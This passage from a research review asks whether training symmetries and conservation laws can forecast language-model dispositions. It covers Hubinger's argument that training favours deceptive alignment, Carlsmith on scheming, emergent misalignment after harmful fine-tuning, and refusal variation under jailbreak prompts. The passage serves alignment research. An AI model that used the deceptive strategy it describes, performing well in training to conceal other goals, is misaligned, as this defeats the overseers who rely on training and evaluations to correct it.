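On each route, the model starts with rough goals that correlate with reward, such as going to the right side of the screen. On the first, the model could become honest if training perfected these goals before it understood that it was in training. Hubinger finds this unlikely, because training improves goals and knowledge at the same time. On the second, training could replace the rough goals with a pointer to the model's concept of the objective, but getting the pointer exactly right might take many corrections. The third extends an existing goal over a longer time, from coins in this episode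 to coins in all future ones. The model would then have a reason to perform well whatever its goal was. Hubinger considers this the shortest route and concludes that both kinds of path dependence favour deception. In 2022, he put the chance of eventual deceptive alignment at about 70% if developers kept scaling up language models without limit. He warned readers not to take his numbers too seriously.

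RobertKirk doubts that extending a goal is such a small change, because the model must already be able to plan over long periods. It might also be easier for training to produce an honest goal early, before the model has that ability.

Carlsmith thinks that "path dependence" mixes up different questions, including whether another random seed would give a different model and whether it matters that training has to build the model step by step. As an example of the second, evolution may never have produced wheels because half a wheel is useless, even if a whole one would work well. The bracket networks varied enormously between seeds, but this alone does not show that gradual construction matters, since repeated random draws from a posterior with two large regions would also vary. Carlsmith guesses that the path does matter and that this makes scheming more likely.

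A theory of training dynamics could test Hubinger's central premise that lengthening a goal's time horizon improves performance faster than correcting a pointer. In the diagonal linear network, the conserved products similarly determine which coefficients grow faster. Such a result for goals would require knowing which weights encode a goal's time horizon, which encode its target, and how strongly the loss pushes on each, and nobody knows this for a language model.

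### Why conservation laws cannot rank goals

Without that description, conservation laws do not support any of these arguments. If gradient flow starts from the same weights twice, once on data that reward honesty and once on data that reward deception, both runs end with the same conserved values, so one cannot tell from those values which behaviour the model learned.

The conservation laws also do not rule out either outcome in advance. In a two-layer ReLU network, the only conserved quantities are the neuron balances, and rescaling a neuron can give its balance any value without changing the network's function. Suppose two such networks fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. If every neuron has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, both networks can be rescaled to match whatever balances training started with, so the laws allow both functions.

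The symmetries behind the laws do not help rank the functions by volume either, because they lower λ by the same amount for every solution at typical weights. A ranking has to come from the degeneracy specific to each solution. Wang and Murfet could estimate this degeneracy for the bracket rules because they already had networks that followed each rule and could tell the networks apart with test strings. Doing the same for scheming would require a schemer and an honest model with the same training loss, a reliable way to tell which was which, and much more precise estimates of λ.

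## Testing predictions of safety-relevant behaviour in language models

Some dispositions are easier to measure than scheming, such as how often a language model refuses harmful requests or gives harmful answers after fine-tuning. Recent studies have measured these dispositions across hundreds of models. None of these studies bases a forecast on a symmetry or a conserved quantity, but they show what such a forecast would have to explain and how accurately.

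### What a successful prediction would look like

Testing a prediction requires a measurable disposition, and the choice of measurement can reverse the result. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model that, after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, became less harmful on one standard test and more harmful on another. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) scored eight behaviours separately, including deception and sycophancy, and found that models with almost the same overall rate of misaligned answers could have very different profiles. A forecast that a model will be more misaligned could therefore be right on average but wrong about particular behaviours.

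Researchers must also write down the forecast and the rule for scoring it before the training run starts. Otherwise, with eight behaviours and several benchmarks to choose from, they can usually find a result afterwards that moved in the predicted direction.

One fine-tuning run is not enough to test a prediction. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares models that differ only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. If a theory predicts a rise of 0.05 and a single run shows that rise, the match could easily be luck.

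The hardest requirement is to beat a forecast based mainly on reading the training data. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built such a forecaster in *Alignment Forecasting*, using fine-tuning runs with 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. An AI system reads a dataset and rates how coherently and how broadly it pushes a model towards misbehaviour. A logistic regression combines these ratings with the failure's frequency in earlier runs and the target model's tendency towards that failure before fine-tuning.

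The researchers tested the forecaster on stronger models and new datasets. It gave cases in which the failure appeared a higher probability than cases in which it did not about 80% of the time (an AUROC of 0.801, where guessing gives 0.5). The mean squared error of its probabilities was 0.134. Failures appeared in about 22% of the test cases, so a constant forecast of 22% would have scored about 0.17. Most of the forecaster's accuracy comes from the data, since the model's prior tendency alone ranked cases worse than chance. The result covers only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and failures in multiple-choice answers, not in open conversation.

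This forecaster gives the same probability to every run that fine-tunes the same model on the same data. A theory based on the weights could improve on it by explaining why such runs differ, if they differ enough to matter.

### How much the data leave open

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured those differences for refusals. They started with 75 models of a billion weights each, which another group had pretrained on 25 data recipes (ways of selecting and filtering text), using three random seeds per recipe. Chang and colleagues gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each model then answered each of 3,212 adversarial prompts 20 times, and an automatic classifier recorded how often it refused.

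A model's refusal profile lists its refusal rate on each prompt. The table gives the average correlation between two models' profiles, corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

| What the two models share | All 25 recipes | Main recipe |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained weights | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Recipe and pretraining seed, but separate runs | not tested | 0.844 |
| Recipe only | 0.811 | 0.814 |
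| Neither recipe nor run | 0.779 | not applicable |

Reordering the safety-training examples barely changes the profile, but changing the pretraining seed changes it substantially. Changing the recipe as well makes little further difference. In all 25 recipes, models that shared pretrained weights were the most alike. The gap in similarity between these models and those that shared only a recipe was slightly larger at 150 and 300 million weights. The gap also appeared when two of the researchers labelled answers from four models by hand.

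These correlations limit how well any predictor that ignores the individual run can do. If each profile is a sum of independent parts, about 78% of its variance is common to all the models, 3% comes from the recipe, 17% from the particular pretraining run and less than 2% from the safety-training seed. A perfect forecast of everything the recipe determines would then correlate with a single run at √0.811, or about 0.90. Most of that accuracy would come from knowing which prompts are difficult for all the models.

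The data matter more for how often a model refuses overall. The data recipe explains 49% of the variance in the overall rate, the pretraining run 32% and the safety-training seed 19%. The recipe's share is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, the order disagreed with the recipes' six-model averages 23% of the time. A forecast of the overall rate based on the data could therefore be useful but still fail for the one model a developer releases.

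To find out what makes one run different from another, the researchers pretrained one model twice more from its original seed. The new runs had the same starting weights and data order as the original but used different hardware and software. They differed from each other only in the small variations that arise when GPUs repeat a calculation. Their profiles correlated at 0.844 on average, which is only about 18% of the way from the correlation between models that share a recipe to the correlation between models that share pretrained weights.

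Two further runs separated the two parts of the seed, starting weights and data order. One used the original run's starting weights with another run's data order, and the other did the reverse. The correlation was 0.822 when runs shared only the starting weights or only the data order, and 0.823 when they shared neither.

This makes it less likely that the conserved quantities at initialization can predict which prompts a model refuses. Those quantities depend only on the starting weights, so runs that share starting weights also share their values. If the values helped to determine refusals, sharing them should have raised the correlation. However, the evidence comes from very few runs, and their starting weights were all drawn in the same way. In the diagonal linear network, the overall scale of the starting weights determined which function the network learned. Nobody has tested whether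 a different scale or balance at the start of pretraining would shift the refusals of every run together.

### Checkpoints that look alike but train differently

A theory of fine-tuning has better prospects because it can start from the pretrained weights. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, these weights and a fixed safety-training procedure together nearly determined the profile. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) found something similar for 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing differently when the same options are worded differently. They fine-tuned two pretrained models on each other's instruction data, and the resulting bias patterns grouped more by pretrained model than by instruction data.

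Here too, a stable average can hide larger variation in individual categories. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten pretraining seeds of one small model. On one benchmark, the overall score for social stereotypes varied by 3.9 percentage points between seeds, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4.

Ordinary evaluations may also miss the properties of a checkpoint that determine how it responds to more training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six versions of a partly pretrained model with a billion weights by continuing its pretraining on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text for each. They then gave all six the same instruction training. Afterwards, the versions scored within about one point of each other on refusal, capability and instruction following.

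The next stage was preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the version that had last been trained on ordinary web text, and by 24.0 in the version that had last been trained on safety-related text. The safety-text version had not started with a higher refusal rate. A reinforcement learning stage on a mathematics task produced the same divergence. When a model was trained on both safety text and web text, the protection depended on the safety text coming last.

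This only loosely resembles the diagonal linear network. Lu and colleagues' versions matched on benchmarks but did not compute the same function, so their different responses to training may be unrelated to positions on a symmetry orbit.

### Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad financial advice. It is a good test for a theory of implicit bias because the examples could teach a model to give bad advice only about money, yet training often produces a model that also behaves harmfully on unrelated questions.

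Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for training runs that would reach a narrower solution. They fine-tuned one 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell (29 schedules, according to the conference abstract). They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the other. The table shows the largest such advantage on a set of questions about harmful behaviour.

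| Number of questions | Largest advantage in points | Correlation of loss with alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 14.4 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 9.1 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.68 |
| 320 | 1.5 | 0.84 |

With 24 questions, some runs seem to fit the data better while staying better aligned. With 320 questions, that advantage almost disappears. On a separate set of 200 everyday questions, the largest advantage was about four points, which the researchers consider small. In this setting, the training loss accounts for most of the differences in alignment between runs, and the schedule has little further effect. Every run used low-rank adaptation and began from the same model, so a different optimizer or starting point might still find a narrower solution.

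Zhang and colleagues were more successful at predicting which questions would receive harmful answers. They recorded the model's internal activations on each question before the harmful fine-tuning and measured their strength along 150 random directions. A regression on these measurements explained between 20% and 50% of the variation between questions in later scores. This shows that the earlier model contains information about which questions will produce misaligned answers. The result is not a forecast in the sense above, because they fitted the regression to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions. It also doesn't address differences between training runs, which a theory of solution selection has to predict.

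Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, found that fine-tuning on different harmful tasks moved the weights in similar directions. Models with weights partway between those of two such fine-tunes were also consistently harmful.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) traced the resemblance to particular attention heads. They fine-tuned one small model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each version, they ranked 368 heads by how strongly each pushed the model's activations towards those typical of misaligned answers. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three versions. Restoring the original model's output at the top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial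 version, while doing so at random heads in the same layers had no such effect. The reduction was smaller in the medical version, from 38.9% to 22.9%, and the test used only nine prompts.

The three versions began as the same checkpoint, with the same numbering of heads and the same coordinates inside them, so they may agree because they inherited a route to harmful behaviour that the checkpoint already contained. Another possible explanation is that there is one misaligned solution and training always finds it. To separate these explanations, one would have to repeat the comparison across independent pretraining runs and undo the symmetries before comparing weights.

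There is some evidence that what a model inherits from pretraining affects how far misalignment spreads after harmful fine-tuning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used a family of artificial tasks and varied how much of the pretraining data showed the behaviour later used for harmful fine-tuning. Misalignment spread further on a hard task when that share was larger, but the share made no difference on an easy task.

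Differences in training data can produce effects that a theorist might attribute to the shape of the loss landscape. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a single model on alternating rounds of bad and good financial advice. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. They also found that sudden turns in the path of the weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

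### What stands between the theory and these models

The exact formulas for the learned function assume that the initial function is simple, often zero everywhere. Fine-tuning starts from a function that already contains everything the model learned in pretraining, and nobody has an equation that predicts the fine-tuned function from the model's balances, although the balances themselves are computable. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, computed them for several released models and found that the query and key matrices in deep layers of Pythia 410M had drifted apart in size by a factor of up to about six. In the larger Pythia 1B, they stayed within about 4% of each other.

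Developers also fine-tune mostly with Adam, whose path depends on the coordinates of the weights. Kim proves a broader result for symmetries that enlarge one matrix and shrink another. If two copies of a model differ by such a rescaling and share a learning rate, no standard optimizer keeps them equivalent. For the network uv, one step of Adam from (1, 1) and one from (c, 1/c) give outputs that differ by

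η(c + 1/c − 2)

With c = 8 and η = 0.01, both copies start with an output of 1, but the difference is 0.06 after one step.

Weight decay is a smaller obstacle in fine-tuning than in pretraining. One of Kim's experiments used n = 200 steps with a learning rate of η = 0.00002 and a decay strength of λ = 0.1. Decay alone multiplies a balance by e^(−2ηλn), so it removes less than 0.1% of the balance in such a run.

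Gradient flow would conserve the same quantities under reinforcement learning, because each update still follows gradients of the network's outputs. But the model trains on its own answers, which change as it learns, so there is no fixed set of targets to determine where training ends.

Even a complete solution for the weights would not directly predict how often a model refuses. That rate is measured over many sampled texts, as labelled by a classifier that makes mistakes. In Chang and colleagues' study, the classifier found no refusal in 53% of answers on average, but a check of its labels reduced the estimate to 28%. No known formula gives such a rate as a function of the weights, so researchers would have to use the theory to predict an intermediate quantity, such as the probability of the first words of a refusal, and then show that it tracks the behaviour.

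### A proposed experiment with equivalent copies

One link between symmetry and disposition can be tested now, without a formula for either. The proposed experiment would take several versions of a model that compute exactly the same function with different weights, fine-tune them identically, and compare their dispositions. No known study has carried out this experiment.

Kim's experiment comes closest to testing such predictions. In a copy of GPT-2 with 774 million weights, he divided the query matrices by 8 and multiplied the key matrices by 8, which leaves the model's function unchanged. He then trained this copy and a reference copy, whose paired matrices he had rescaled to equal size, on the same text for 200 steps of AdamW. Afterwards, the two copies disagreed about the most likely next token at 7.3% of positions in new text. When Kim rescaled the edited copy in the same way as the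 reference before training, the two made identical predictions throughout. Kim made this comparison only once, on ordinary text, and did not measure refusals or any other disposition.

Rescaling can make training worse, which is a drawback in a safety test. In another of Kim's experiments, a rescaling that initially had little effect on the loss raised the final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 20.8 to 24.6. A change in refusals after such an edit might only reflect a less capable model. Rotations are better because they preserve the norm of every matrix. In models with rotary encoding, one can rotate the value matrix of each attention head and apply the reverse rotation to its output matrix. With grouped-query attention, all the heads in a group need the same rotation.

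The experiment could use an open model with about a billion weights and eight randomly rotated copies of it. Each copy would be trained twice on the same examples in the same order, once with Adam and once with scalar-Adam, an equivariant variant that uses a single shared step size. Muon is also equivariant, but it amplified rounding errors in Singh's transformer experiment, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that it can disrupt what a model learned under Adam. Scalar-Adam might cause similar disruption, so the important comparison is between copies trained with the same optimizer.

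The experiment would use two fine-tuning sets, one with harmful advice and one with good answers of matched length to the same questions. It would measure each copy's refusal profile and its scores on several kinds of misaligned behaviour. With 3,000 prompts and 20 answers to each, sampling error in the overall refusal rate would be at most about 0.2 percentage points.

The theory predicts that copies trained with scalar-Adam should remain the same function, apart from rounding, and so have the same dispositions. Adding random changes the size of rounding errors to another copy would show how much disagreement to expect from rounding. Copies trained with Adam should become different functions, but the theory does not predict whether their dispositions will differ noticeably. Any difference could be compared with the variation across several runs that use the same examples in different orders.

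If the copies differ clearly under Adam but not under scalar-Adam, that would be the first measured effect of a parameter symmetry on a safety-relevant disposition. That result alone would not let us predict which copy becomes more harmful. To do so, one could use the gradients to calculate how Adam's first few steps would change each copy's probability of refusing, rank the copies before training, and check the ranking on new rotations. A forecast based only on the data must give every copy the same score, so any ranking that reliably beats chance would add predictive information.

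The difference may well be too small to detect. In Chang and colleagues' models, changing the order of examples in safety training left the refusal profiles correlated at 0.984, and rotating the weights may have no larger an effect. If the copies trained with Adam agree in their dispositions as closely as those trained with scalar-Adam, the next thing to test would be the scale and balance of the weights at the start of pretraining, though each trial would require a full pretraining run.
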